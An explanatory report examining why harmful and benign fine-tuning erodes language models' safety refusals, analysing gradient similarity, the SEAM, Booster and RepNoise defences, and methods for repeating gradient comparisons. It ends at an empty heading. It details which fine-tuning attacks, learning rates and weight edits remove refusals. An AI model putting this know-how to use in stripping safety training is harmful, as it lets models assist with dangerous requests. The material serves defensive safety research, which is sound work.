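# Comparing harmful and benign gradients to explain why fine-tuning breaks safety training

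## Background: fine-tuning, gradients and the loss of safety training

Companies that release language models usually train them to refuse requests for help with harmful acts. Further training on new data, called fine-tuning, can weaken or remove those refusals, sometimes even when the new data contain nothing harmful. One proposed explanation involves gradients, the quantities a training algorithm uses to calculate how to change a model. If harmful and harmless data produce similar gradients, training on harmless data might undo the refusals as a side effect.

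A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training on a very large body of text makes the model fluent and knowledgeable, but the model does not yet reliably follow instructions or decline them. Developers train it to do so in a second stage, most often through instruction tuning, which uses written examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers. This report uses "aligned model" in a narrow sense, to mean a language model trained to refuse harmful requests and answer ordinary ones.

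Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a comparatively small dataset, usually to make it better at one task or give it a certain style. Each example pairs a request with the desired answer. For a summarising task, the request contains a dialogue and the answer is a human-written summary. Harmful fine-tuning uses the same format and algorithm, but the requests are harmful and the answers comply with them. Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content. The two can be hard to tell apart, because an attacker can write examples that look innocent but are meant to weaken the model's refusals, for instance by training it to describe itself as absolutely obedient.

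### How far refusals fall

Later papers trace the finding to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They wrote 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, and counted the share of answers with the worst score. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, that share rose from 1.8% to 88.8% after fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20. The same attack on Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0% with only five updates of the weights. One pass through Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share less, from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2.

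In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned newer models on 100 harmful pairs and, separately, on three benign datasets: dialogue summaries (SAMSum), database queries (SQL Create) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They measured the attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful test requests that the model answers instead of refusing, as judged by an automatic classifier.

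| Model | Before | 100 harmful pairs | Summaries | Database queries | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 30.9% | 18.5% | 7.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 45.2% | 34.5% | 29.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 33.9% | 27.0% | 14.5% |

Harmful data left all three models almost equally unsafe, whatever their starting point. The effect of benign data varied with the dataset, and in every model summaries did the most damage and mathematics the least. Benign training also improved the models at the intended tasks. Llama's score for summary quality rose from 42.5 to 71.3, so a developer who checked only task performance would have seen a success. Zhang and colleagues also found the effect in a commercial model, GPT-4.1, which went from 0% to 12.4% after fine-tuning on the database queries. OpenAI does not publish that model's weights, so outsiders can observe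 the damage but cannot compute the gradients.

Figures from different papers are hard to compare. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same 330 requests as Zhang and colleagues but a different judge, and its starting rate for Llama-3.1-8B was 6.2% rather than 1.5%. Fine-tuning all the weights on 100 Alpaca examples raised the rate to 75.4%. With LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices added to them, the rate was 2.4% after 100 examples and 44.8% after 5,000. The fully fine-tuned model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, which suggests that the training was rather aggressive. *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) applied LoRA to Llama-3.1-8B with the Alpaca data, and the average rate rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. The starting rate was high because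 the tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts optimised to get past refusals.

A comparison of harmful and benign gradients over all the weights, made once before training begins, gives the same result whichever training recipe follows. It might therefore explain why a model is vulnerable to damage, but it cannot alone explain why one recipe produces 75.4% and another 2.4%.

### Loss, gradient and a single step

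The loss is a number that measures how badly the model predicts the answer in a training example. For a request x and a target answer y it is

L = −log p(y | x; θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters and p is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. A model that gives a token probability 0.5 incurs a loss of about 0.69 on it, and one that gives it 0.01 incurs about 4.6. The loss on an answer adds these up over its tokens (or averages them). On a harmful request paired with a compliant answer, an aligned model typically has a high loss, because it gives that answer a low probability.

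The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry is a slope: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly while the others stayed put. Training algorithms normally work on a batch, a small group of examples taken together, and the batch's gradient is the average of the gradients of its examples. A gradient step then moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

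θ_new = θ − h g(z).

Here g(z) is the gradient on example z, and h is the step size, or learning rate. The harmful gradient is computed on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, the benign gradient on ordinary instructions and answers, and the refusal gradient (some papers call it the safety gradient) on harmful requests paired with refusals.

A step on example z lowers the loss on z, provided that it is small enough. Its effect on some other example z′ takes two lines to work out. Over a short distance the loss on z′ is close to a straight line in every parameter, so its change is roughly each parameter's slope times that parameter's movement, summed over all parameters. This sum is a dot product:

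L(z′; θ_new) − L(z′; θ) ≈ g(z′) · (θ_new − θ).

The movement is −h g(z). Putting that in and reversing the sign gives

L(z′; θ) − L(z′; θ_new) ≈ h [g(z) · g(z′)].

A gradient step of size h on example z lowers the loss on example z′ by about h times the dot product of their gradients. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, call this transfer when the dot product is positive, since learning one example helps with the other, and interference when it is negative. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used the approximation to find which training examples influenced a given prediction, and recent surveys such as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still present it for that purpose. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your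 Safe Data?*, applied it to the loss of safety training, with a benign example as z and a harmful one as z′.

A model with two parameters can illustrate how training on a benign example lowers the loss on a harmful answer. Suppose the harmful answer has a loss of 2.00 and a gradient of (3, 4), and the step size is 0.01. If a benign example has gradient (4, 3), a training step on it moves the parameters by (−0.04, −0.03), and the harmful loss changes by 3 × (−0.04) + 4 × (−0.03) = −0.24. The table adds two other benign examples.

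| Benign gradient | Dot product with (3, 4) | Harmful loss after one step | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | about 1.76 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | about 2.00 | 0 |
| (−3, 0) | −9 | about 2.09 | −0.6 |

Benign training makes the harmful answer more probable in the first row, leaves its probability unchanged in the second, and makes it less probable in the third. The calculation does not depend on what the examples are about, so a benign example can have the first kind of gradient even if it contains no objectionable words.

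The identity is an approximation, and its error grows with the square of the step size. Garima and colleagues compared predicted and actual changes in loss at each step on a network of 240,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, and found a correlation of 0.978. This supports the algebra but is weak evidence about models with billions of parameters. The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into steps, is a more practical worry. The derivation assumes that the step points exactly against the gradient, but most fine-tuning of language models uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale each parameter's movement separately. Adam's first step moves every parameter by about the same amount, using only the sign of its slope. In the second row above, the movement would be about (−0.01, +0.01) and the harmful loss would rise by about 0.01, although the two gradients are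 exactly perpendicular. A first-order prediction is still possible, but it has to use the step the optimiser actually takes.

### Cosine similarity and principal components

The dot product mixes two things, the directions of the gradients and their lengths. Doubling a gradient doubles every dot product it enters. Cosine similarity removes the lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. It is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors: 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular, −1 for opposite. In the example, (4, 3) and (8, 6) have the same cosine similarity with the harmful gradient, though a step on the second lowers the harmful loss twice as much.

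Researchers often prefer the cosine because a few examples with very large gradients can otherwise dominate a comparison. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes this problem in earlier work on influence. In language models, He and colleagues found that raw gradients favoured short answers, so they normalised them. However, the cosine does not predict the size of the change in loss. Two gradients can point in almost the same direction and still have little effect on each other if one is tiny.

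Cosine similarity compares two vectors at a time. To look at two hundred gradients at once, each with millions of entries, researchers reduce them to a few coordinates, usually with principal component analysis. If a cloud of points is shaped like a surfboard, long, fairly wide and thin, the first principal component (PC1) runs along its length, the direction in which the points spread most around their mean. The second (PC2) is perpendicular to the first and runs across the board, and the third (PC3) goes through its thickness. A plot of PC1 against PC2 shows the board from above, while a plot of PC2 against PC3 shows it end-on. If the red points are near the nose and the blue ones near the tail, they form two separate groups in the first plot. They overlap in the second because it leaves out PC1, the direction that separates them.

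When the method is applied to gradients, each point is the gradient of one batch, and the space has one dimension for every parameter in the analysis. The method finds its directions from the spread of the points alone, without using the labels "harmful" and "benign" or any information about refusals.

### The explanation as a chain

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, plotted harmful and benign gradients in this way and took their overlap in an undefended model as a partial explanation of why benign fine-tuning can break the model's refusals. Spelled out, the reasoning is that benign and harmful gradients point in similar directions, so steps on benign data also lower the loss on harmful answers, which makes the model stop refusing.

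The identity connects the first link to the second, but only for one small step and with the sizes of the gradients taken into account. No such identity connects the second to the third. He and colleagues offer only the intuition that data which lower the loss on harmful examples are more likely to lead to jailbreaking, and they warn that the two goals may not coincide. For example, suppose an aligned model opens with a refusal 98% of the time when it gets a harmful request, and gives the first word of a compliant answer a probability of 0.001. Training that raises this probability tenfold cuts the loss on that word from 6.9 to 4.6, a large improvement by the standards of training, but the model still refuses almost every time. Refusals can also weaken without a fall in the loss on harmful examples, if benign steps raise the loss on refusals and the probability shifts to answers outside the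 harmful dataset. For that reason, He and colleagues compared benign examples with the refusal gradient as well as the harmful one. Zhang and colleagues studied the refusal gradient itself and found that a few directions account for most of it.

Researchers can test each link separately. They can test the first by measuring the angles between gradients, which requires no training. To test the second, they fine-tune the model on benign data and record the loss on harmful answers after each step. To test the third, they record the loss and also have a judge rate the model's actual answers to harmful requests. A result for one link does not carry over to the next. Guo and colleagues regard conflict between the gradients of ordinary tasks and safety as the field's dominant explanation for the damage, but dispute that it is the primary cause.

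All three links share another difficulty because gradients change during fine-tuning, which can take anywhere from a handful of steps to many thousands. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that the first updates may well avoid the directions on which refusals depend, but that curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move, later bends the path of training into them. If so, a model whose harmful and benign gradients are nearly perpendicular at the start could pass every check made then and still lose its refusals.

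## The published comparison of harmful and benign gradients

Wang and colleagues drew their gradient plots to explain how a defence called SEAM works, and they mention benign fine-tuning only in passing. SEAM alters an aligned model so that training it to answer harmful requests should leave it unable to write coherent text. They posted the work in May 2025 and later revised it for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. The plots appear near the end as a "mechanistic explanation" and compare the altered model with the undefended one.

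In the preprint, Wang and colleagues argue that earlier defences make harmful training harder but leave the model trainable on harmful data, because following the harmful gradient still lowers the harmful loss. They supported this with a small experiment in which they ranked the weights of each defended model by how far the defence had moved them, froze the ones that had moved most, and ran harmful fine-tuning on the rest. Freezing made little difference to the attack. They therefore designed SEAM to change the directions of the gradients.

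### The design of the figure

The main figure has one panel for the undefended model, Llama-2-7b-Chat, and one for each of three versions of it trained with a defence (Booster, RepNoise or SEAM). For each model, Wang and colleagues computed gradients on 100 harmful batches from BeaverTails, a public set of questions and answers covering 14 categories of harm, and 100 benign batches from Alpaca.

They kept only the gradient entries for one weight matrix, which the model's code calls layers.12.self_attn.q_proj.weight. It is in the thirteenth of 32 layers (the numbering starts at zero), in the attention mechanism, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, so each gradient has about 16.8 million entries, or 0.25% of the model's parameters. They chose a middle layer because gradients there tend to be large.

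They then ran a principal component analysis and plotted PC2 against PC3. It is unusual to leave out PC1, the direction of greatest variation, but they did so because the harmful and benign gradients differ strongly along it in every model, including the undefended one. They attribute this difference to the "inherently distinct nature" of the two kinds of data. Because the difference appears in every model, it cannot explain why the models behave differently. They expected the plane of PC2 and PC3 to show subtler differences between the defences.

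The choice makes sense for that purpose, but it makes the undefended panel less useful on its own, because the panel doesn't show the largest difference between its harmful and benign gradients.

An appendix repeats the comparison for four groups of parameters in layer 14: the query and value attention matrices, one feed-forward matrix, and a much smaller set of normalisation weights. The paper does not give the batch size behind the plots or the share of the variation that each component accounts for. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2026) released their code under the title *Self-Destructive Language Model*, with instructions for preparing the data, training the model and evaluating it, but not for producing the gradient plots.

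### The authors' reading of each panel

In the undefended model, the harmful and benign gradients "appear inseparable". Wang and colleagues write that this "partially explains" why fine-tuning on benign data can compromise a model's refusals. They cite Qi and colleagues as evidence that this happens, and don't discuss it further in that part of the paper.

The Booster panel shows the harmful and benign gradients further apart. Booster (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trains a model so that one step on harmful data lowers the harmful loss as little as possible. It works well against attackers who slip a few harmful examples into a benign dataset. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the separation between the two groups, saying that the combined gradient of such a dataset stays close to the benign gradients and relatively far from the harmful ones.

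Booster's training objective contains no benign gradient, however. To the usual loss on refusals it adds a penalty proportional to

L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ − r u_harm),

where L_harm is the harmful loss, r is the length of a trial step, and u_harm is the harmful gradient scaled to length 1. For a small step, the approximation from the previous section makes this difference about r‖g_harm‖, the step length times the length of the harmful gradient. So Booster should mainly shorten the harmful gradient, and the greater separation in the plot looks like a by-product.

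*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) introduces RepNoise, which trains a model so that its internal activations on harmful text resemble random noise. Its three loss terms keep the model's loss on harmless text low, raise the loss on harmful text, and penalise the distance between the activations on harmful text and Gaussian noise. In the plot, Wang and colleagues see harmful gradients that "appear randomly distributed". This is plausible, since the gradient of a weight matrix depends on the activations that enter it. But they judge the harmful and benign gradients insufficiently separated, and argue that over many batches the harmful gradients still add up to something like the benign ones. They think this is why RepNoise fails against attackers who use more data or a higher learning rate.

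That failure did not appear in the original tests. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned their defended model on up to 10,000 harmful examples at learning rates up to 8e-5 (0.00008), and its harmfulness score never exceeded 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the undefended model reached 0.74. Wang and colleagues tested rates up to 2e-4 and found that most earlier defences failed at 8e-5 or above. Huang and colleagues cite later studies in which RepNoise failed under some attacks.

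In the SEAM panel, the harmful and benign gradients point in opposing directions. Wang and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning must move the model against its benign gradients, and so damage its general abilities. They report the same pattern for all four groups of parameters in layer 14, where the angle between the two gradients always exceeded 90 degrees. They measured this angle after projecting the gradients onto the plotted plane, so it may differ from the angle in the full gradient space.

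### How SEAM opposes the gradients

SEAM trains for this opposition directly. One term of its training loss, L_cos, is the cosine similarity between the harmful gradient g_harm and the benign gradient g_ben, each taken over all the parameters. Lowering L_cos pushes the two gradients towards opposite directions. Suppose the harmful gradient is (3, 4), as in the earlier example, and SEAM has turned the benign gradient to (−4, −3), which gives a cosine of −0.96. An attacker's step of size 0.01 on the harmful data then lowers the harmful loss by about 0.25 and raises the benign loss by about 0.24. The step still makes harmful answers more probable, but it also reduces the model's general competence.

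Conversely, a step of the same size on the benign example would raise the harmful loss by about 0.24, so ordinary fine-tuning of a SEAM model should, if anything, make harmful answers less likely.

A short attack might succeed before the damage builds up. The second term, the unlearning loss, is meant to prevent this by making the attack take longer. It is the harmful loss with its sign reversed, so minimising it raises the loss on harmful answers, which an attacker must then bring back down. Raising a loss without limit can wreck a model, so Wang and colleagues apply a logarithm, which weakens the term's effect as the harmful loss grows.

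The third term is an ordinary loss on refusals. GPT-4o wrote a refusal to each harmful request in the training set, and SEAM trains the model to produce it. Wang and colleagues call this the utility preservation loss, although it involves no ordinary tasks. They report that it kept the model's general abilities intact better than training on benign answers did, and suggest that it steadies the model's internal representation of harmful requests while the unlearning loss pulls on them. The full loss is

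L = L_unlearn + α L_refuse + β L_cos,

with α = 1 and β = 0.01. They trained for 500 steps on 4,000 examples from BeaverTails and 4,000 from Alpaca. The Alpaca examples enter only through the cosine. SEAM uses them to find the benign direction and never trains the model to give the answers in them.

The cosine term is hard to optimise. Training requires the gradient of every term in the loss, but the cosine is itself computed from gradients, so its gradient depends on how those gradients change as the parameters move. The Hessian describes these changes. It is a table of second derivatives with one row and one column per parameter, so for a model with 6.7 billion parameters it would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to compute or store.

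Wang and colleagues avoid the table by estimating only the two products they need. Let u_harm and u_ben be the two gradients scaled to length 1, and c their cosine similarity. The cosine rises fastest when the harmful gradient turns towards

d_harm = u_ben − c u_harm,

which is the part of the benign direction perpendicular to the harmful gradient. (The parallel part would only change the gradient's length, which the cosine ignores.) What training requires is the Hessian of the harmful loss multiplied by this vector. That product describes how the harmful gradient changes along d_harm, and two gradient computations are enough to estimate it:

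H_harm d_harm ≈ [g_harm(θ + ε d_harm) − g_harm(θ)] / ε.

The method computes the harmful gradient at the current parameters, shifts the parameters by a small amount ε along d_harm, computes the gradient again, and divides the difference by ε. It does the same for the benign gradient with the roles exchanged, divides each result by the length of its gradient, and adds the two. (The paper's algorithm box swaps the two directions of the shift, but its derivation supports the version here.) The theoretical error grows with ε, but if ε is too small, rounding errors obscure the difference between the gradients. Wang and colleagues chose 0.001. Including the cosine term roughly tripled the training time.

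During training, the cosine fell sharply within about 250 steps and then levelled off. This curve is better evidence of opposition than the scatter plots because it shows the quantity itself rather than a projection of part of it. But the curve comes from the data SEAM trained on, and harmful examples from elsewhere might show weaker opposition.

### Results under harmful fine-tuning

To test the defence, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the undefended model and the SEAM model on 1,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails that SEAM had not used. Each attack updated all the weights for 250 steps with AdamW, at one of five learning rates from 2e-5 to 2e-4.

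They took two measurements after each attack. The harmfulness score is the average rating, as a percentage, from the classifier of Rosati and colleagues, which rates how likely each answer to a harmful request is to be harmful. It is not an attack success rate. The zero-shot score is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, with no example answers in the prompt. The table's first row gives the scores before any attack, and the rows below give means and standard deviations over 20 runs with different random seeds.

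| Learning rate | Undefended: harmfulness | Undefended: zero-shot | SEAM: harmfulness | SEAM: zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 5.0 | 51.6 | 5.0 | 50.8 |
| 2e-5 | 47.3 ± 6.5 | 51.7 ± 0.3 | 2.6 ± 0.7 | 47.9 ± 0.7 |
| 5e-5 | 77.5 ± 1.9 | 50.6 ± 0.4 | 3.1 ± 0.8 | 42.7 ± 0.9 |
| 8e-5 | 80.4 ± 1.3 | 49.7 ± 0.3 | 5.5 ± 1.2 | 39.3 ± 1.4 |
| 1e-4 | 78.8 ± 1.1 | 49.8 ± 0.5 | 0.2 ± 0.0 | 25.8 ± 0.7 |
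| 2e-4 | 79.5 ± 0.9 | 50.2 ± 0.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 26.6 ± 0.1 |

The undefended model became harmful at every learning rate and lost almost none of its general ability. The SEAM model never became harmful by this measure, but the reason depends on the learning rate. In the sample answers at 5e-5, it still refuses in fluent English. At 1e-4, it produces strings of "the", "to" and "a", and its zero-shot score is close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. Harmfulness is therefore near zero in the last two rows because the model is broken, as intended.

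Opposed gradients are a less convincing explanation for the refusals at lower rates, because a harmful step can still lower the harmful loss when the gradients are opposed. The unlearning loss seems a more likely reason, since it leaves the attacker with more to undo.

The harmfulness classifier tends to react to affirmative words such as "sure", so Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the answers. GPT-4o rated the SEAM model's harmfulness at 2.0% or below after every attack, and the undefended model's between 44.7% and 77.0%. The SEAM model could still be fine-tuned for useful tasks. After training on school mathematics problems, it scored 17.3%, compared with 18.8% for the undefended model. After training to classify the sentiment of film reviews, it scored 94.4%, compared with 94.0%.

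Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness score exceeds 10% while its zero-shot score stays above 30%. They report that none of 11 attacks on Llama-2 met both conditions. The attacks included ones with 10,000 examples, with LoRA, and with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW. A slower attack came close, with a harmfulness score of 9.7% and a zero-shot score of 40.5% after 2,500 steps at a learning rate of 5e-6.

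Other results in the paper also cross the line, besides those from the test in which Wang and colleagues cut the weight of the cosine term a hundredfold. With SEAM, Llama-3.2-3B reached 17.5% harmfulness with a zero-shot score of 40.4% at a learning rate of 1e-4, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 12.6% with 35.5% at 5e-5. Llama-2 reached 11.7% with 49.7% when SEAM had trained on seven of the BeaverTails categories and the attack used the other seven. These are still large improvements for the two Llama-3 models, whose undefended versions scored above 77% harmfulness under the same attacks. The gain was smaller in the test on new categories because the undefended score was only 27.1%.

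The protection also covers only attacks that train on harmful data. When Wang and colleagues edited the weights to remove the direction that refusals depend on, without any harmful fine-tuning, the attack succeeded on 98% of requests to the SEAM model and 99% of requests to the undefended one.

### Observation and inference in the figure

The interpretation of the SEAM panel is the best supported. The cosine loss trains the harmful and benign gradients to oppose each other, the cosine fell during training, and the collapse at high learning rates is the kind of damage that opposed gradients should cause. Wang and colleagues call the movement against the benign gradients inevitable, but the plot cannot establish that, because it records the gradients only at one moment, before the attack. The damage builds up over hundreds of steps only if the gradients stay opposed as the parameters move.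 The damage also depends on the training method. With LoRA on the query and value matrices, training on 10,000 harmful examples lowered the SEAM model's zero-shot score by only two or three points, and its harmfulness score stayed below 7%.

Their explanation of RepNoise's weakness is incomplete. A small step against the harmful gradient, with step size h, lowers the harmful loss by about h‖g_harm‖², regardless of where the benign gradients point. Resemblance to benign gradients therefore cannot explain why an attacker can restore harmful answers, though it could explain why the model is still capable afterwards.

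The explanation of Booster has a similar problem. If 5% of a dataset is harmful, benign examples will usually dominate the average gradient in the undefended model too, unless the harmful gradients are much larger. Separation could still help if it stopped the benign steps from lowering the harmful loss, but Wang and colleagues did not measure whether it does.

For the undefended model, Wang and colleagues show only that the gradients of harmful and benign batches overlap in one matrix, in the plane of PC2 and PC3. Using this overlap to explain why benign fine-tuning damages safety training requires assuming that it carries over to the full gradients, although they also found a strong difference along PC1. That difference does not refute the explanation, because PC1 measures variation around the mean, and two groups can differ clearly along it while both point in much the same overall direction.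 The explanation requires the dot product between harmful and benign gradients to be positive, and the plot does not show whether it is.

The paper also reports little of the damage that the overlap is supposed to explain. On their conference poster, Wang and colleagues say that even purely benign data can jailbreak a model, but in their test the undefended model's harmfulness score was 5.0% both before and after fine-tuning on clean Alpaca data. Huang and colleagues likewise found little damage when they fine-tuned an aligned Llama-2-7B on SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled by sentiment. The harmful loss rose slightly instead of falling, and the model's answers to harmful requests became hardly more harmful. Qi and colleagues did find damage from Alpaca in Llama-2-7b-Chat, the model in the undefended panel, but they used a different training recipe and a different judge.

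## Computing the gradients and their principal components

Wang and colleagues don't specify the batch size for the SEAM comparison, which answer tokens enter the loss, or whether to rescale the gradients to a common length. Anyone repeating the comparison has to make these choices, and any of them can determine whether the harmful and benign points overlap in the plot.

### Matched data

BeaverTails and Alpaca differ in topic, answer length and style as well as harm, and the gradient depends on all of these. The BeaverTails requests concern subjects such as animal abuse and hate speech. Alpaca contains tasks such as naming five US presidents or adding 2 and 6, and some of its answers are a single number. Style alone can have a large effect. When He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat on 100 random Alpaca examples, the attack success rate was 13.0%, but it was 55.5% when they rewrote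 the answers as lists before fine-tuning.

Two further sets help to separate these influences.

| Set | Requests | Answers | Differs from the harmful set in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | BeaverTails | compliant | – |
| Refusal | the same BeaverTails requests | refusals | the answer only |
| Sensitive | harmless requests that sound dangerous | helpful | harm, and topic to a lesser degree |
| Benign | Alpaca | helpful | harm, topic, length and style |

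The refusal set is easy to build, and the GPT-4o refusals that Wang and colleagues used to train SEAM already provide one. *Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a defence against harmful fine-tuning, likewise pairs each harmful request with a compliant answer and a refusal. Because the requests are identical, any difference between the harmful and refusal gradients must come from the answers.

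The refusals need some care because both their wording and their source affect the gradients. He and colleagues used one group of refusals that mostly opened with the same sentence and a more varied group that gave reasons for declining. If every refusal opens with the same sentence, their gradients will cluster tightly simply because the text repeats. A refusal that the model generated itself has a low loss, so its gradient is probably small, while one written by GPT-4o uses wording the model is less likely to produce and should give a larger gradient.

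The sensitive set can come from Wang and colleagues' test of over-refusal. They drew 2,000 requests from OR-Bench, a collection of prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, and had GPT-5-mini answer them. If the gradients of these examples lie among the harmful ones, the plot is probably separating examples by topic rather than by harm. If they lie among the Alpaca gradients, topic is a less likely explanation. The set is also interesting because fine-tuning the undefended model on it with LoRA lowered the share of unsafe requests the model refused from 100% to 90%.

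All the sets should use the same prompt template (the fixed text and markers around each request). Otherwise the components may reflect differences between templates. Sampling harmful and benign examples with similar answer lengths removes another difference between the sets.

If the model has been defended, the examples also have to be ones the defence was not trained on, because harmful gradients might look unusual only on its training examples. Nguyen and colleagues observed overlap between the BeaverTails subsets commonly used to train defences, attack them and evaluate the result. They built three subsets that do not overlap, with 4,972, 4,986 and 699 items.

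### The first tokens of the answer

The loss should cover only the answer. If it also covers the request, part of the gradient comes from predicting the request, which reintroduces the difference in topics.

He and colleagues used only the first ten tokens of each answer because they found the resulting gradients more informative. They reasoned that the opening usually shows whether the model is refusing. They give little evidence for choosing ten tokens. When they used gradients to select benign training data, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 54.8% with a ten-token window and 44.8% with a five-token window. They give no such figure for whole answers.

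Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They measured the loss and the length of the gradient at each token position for 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. In Llama-2-7b-Chat, both were much larger at the first few positions than later. Six gradient steps on these examples raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the model's output probabilities changed most at the same early positions.

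A short calculation shows why a high loss and a large gradient go together. The model computes a raw score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the slope of the loss with respect to that token's score is

p − 1.

The slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit is −0.999 if the token has probability 0.001, and −0.1 if it has probability 0.9. Backpropagation uses these slopes to compute the gradient of every weight, so low-probability tokens usually contribute most. An aligned model gives the opening of a compliant answer to a harmful request a very low probability. The rest of the answer has a much higher probability because it follows naturally from the opening.

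The same thing happens with refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues took Llama-2-7B before any safety training and started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. Safety training therefore has little left to change after the opening words. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) develops this theoretically. It argues that the first training step barely changes the probabilities at late positions, so the gradient there stays small at the next step, and so on through training.

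*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives two more general reasons. Late tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes their gradient. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so many terms of the loss contribute to their gradient. But both reasons apply to any text, so they cannot explain why early positions would matter more for safety than for, say, arithmetic.

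An experiment by Qi, Panda and colleagues supports the focus on early tokens. They changed the training loss to keep the model's probabilities close to their original values, with a much tighter constraint on the first five tokens than on the rest. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% with ordinary training. After fine-tuning on dialogue summaries, it was 3.2% instead of 23.4%, and the summaries were almost as good as with ordinary training.

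A ten-token window does not suit every model, though. Researchers can see where safety training changed a model by computing the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the aligned model and an unaligned version at each token position. In Llama-2-7b-Chat, the divergence is concentrated in the first few tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses the request before deciding, and its divergence is spread over the assessment, peaks near the token that states the decision, and then fades. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence that stays high well into the answer. A ten-token window could miss most of what safety training changed in models like these.

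*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) has the aligned model answer harmful requests, then selects the tokens whose probabilities differ most between the aligned and base models, instead of using a fixed window. This requires access to the base model, which developers do not always release.

For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it seems sensible to compute the gradients twice, once on the first ten tokens of each answer and once on the whole answer. If the harmful and benign groups overlap in only one version, the overlap depends on how many tokens are used. The openings of answers are formulaic, so a cluster in the ten-token version may just be the answers that begin with "1."

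### Batch size and number of batches

A batch gradient is an average, so the random differences between examples partly cancel. Along any one direction, averaging B examples divides the standard deviation by √B but leaves the distance between the harmful and benign means unchanged. Suppose the means are 1 unit apart and the gradients of individual examples in each group have a standard deviation of 2. Batches of 4 reduce the standard deviation to 1, which still leaves the two groups overlapping heavily, while batches of 64 reduce it to 0.25, so the groups overlap only slightly.

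The model and the data are the same in both cases, so whether gradients look "inseparable", as Wang and colleagues describe those of the undefended model, depends partly on batch size. Comparing their panels with each other is safer, provided that they used the same batch size for every model. Batch size also affects cosine similarities.

There is no single right size. Batches of the size used in fine-tuning resemble the steps that training will take, but that size varies: Wang and colleagues attacked with batches of 4, and Qi, Panda and colleagues with batches of 64. Single examples keep the most information. If a researcher stores the dot products between all single-example gradients, the dot product of two batch gradients is just the average over all pairs with one example from each batch:

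g_A · g_B = (1/B²) Σ g_i · g_j, with i in batch A and j in batch B.

One set of gradients then covers every batch size. It costs more storage, because 200 batches of 8 contain 1,600 examples.

This formula assumes that every example counts equally. Training code often averages the loss over all answer tokens in a batch, so a 300-token answer has thirty times the weight of a 10-token answer. Nguyen and colleagues assume for simplicity that all answers have similar lengths. A fixed ten-token window makes this assumption nearly true.

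After centring, the gradients from 200 batches vary along at most 199 directions, however many parameters the matrix has. Directions estimated from so few points can be unstable, especially when two components account for similar amounts of variation, because a slightly different sample can then swap or mix them. This is a particular concern for a plot of PC2 against PC3. A simple check is to split the batches at random into two halves, compute the components in each and see whether the same pattern appears.

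The groups should also be the same size. If a fraction q of the gradients is harmful and the group means are a distance D apart, the difference between the means contributes q(1 − q)D² to the total variance. That is 0.25D² for equal groups but 0.09D² for a 90/10 split. With unequal groups, the same difference could therefore drop from PC1 to a later component.

### Normalisation

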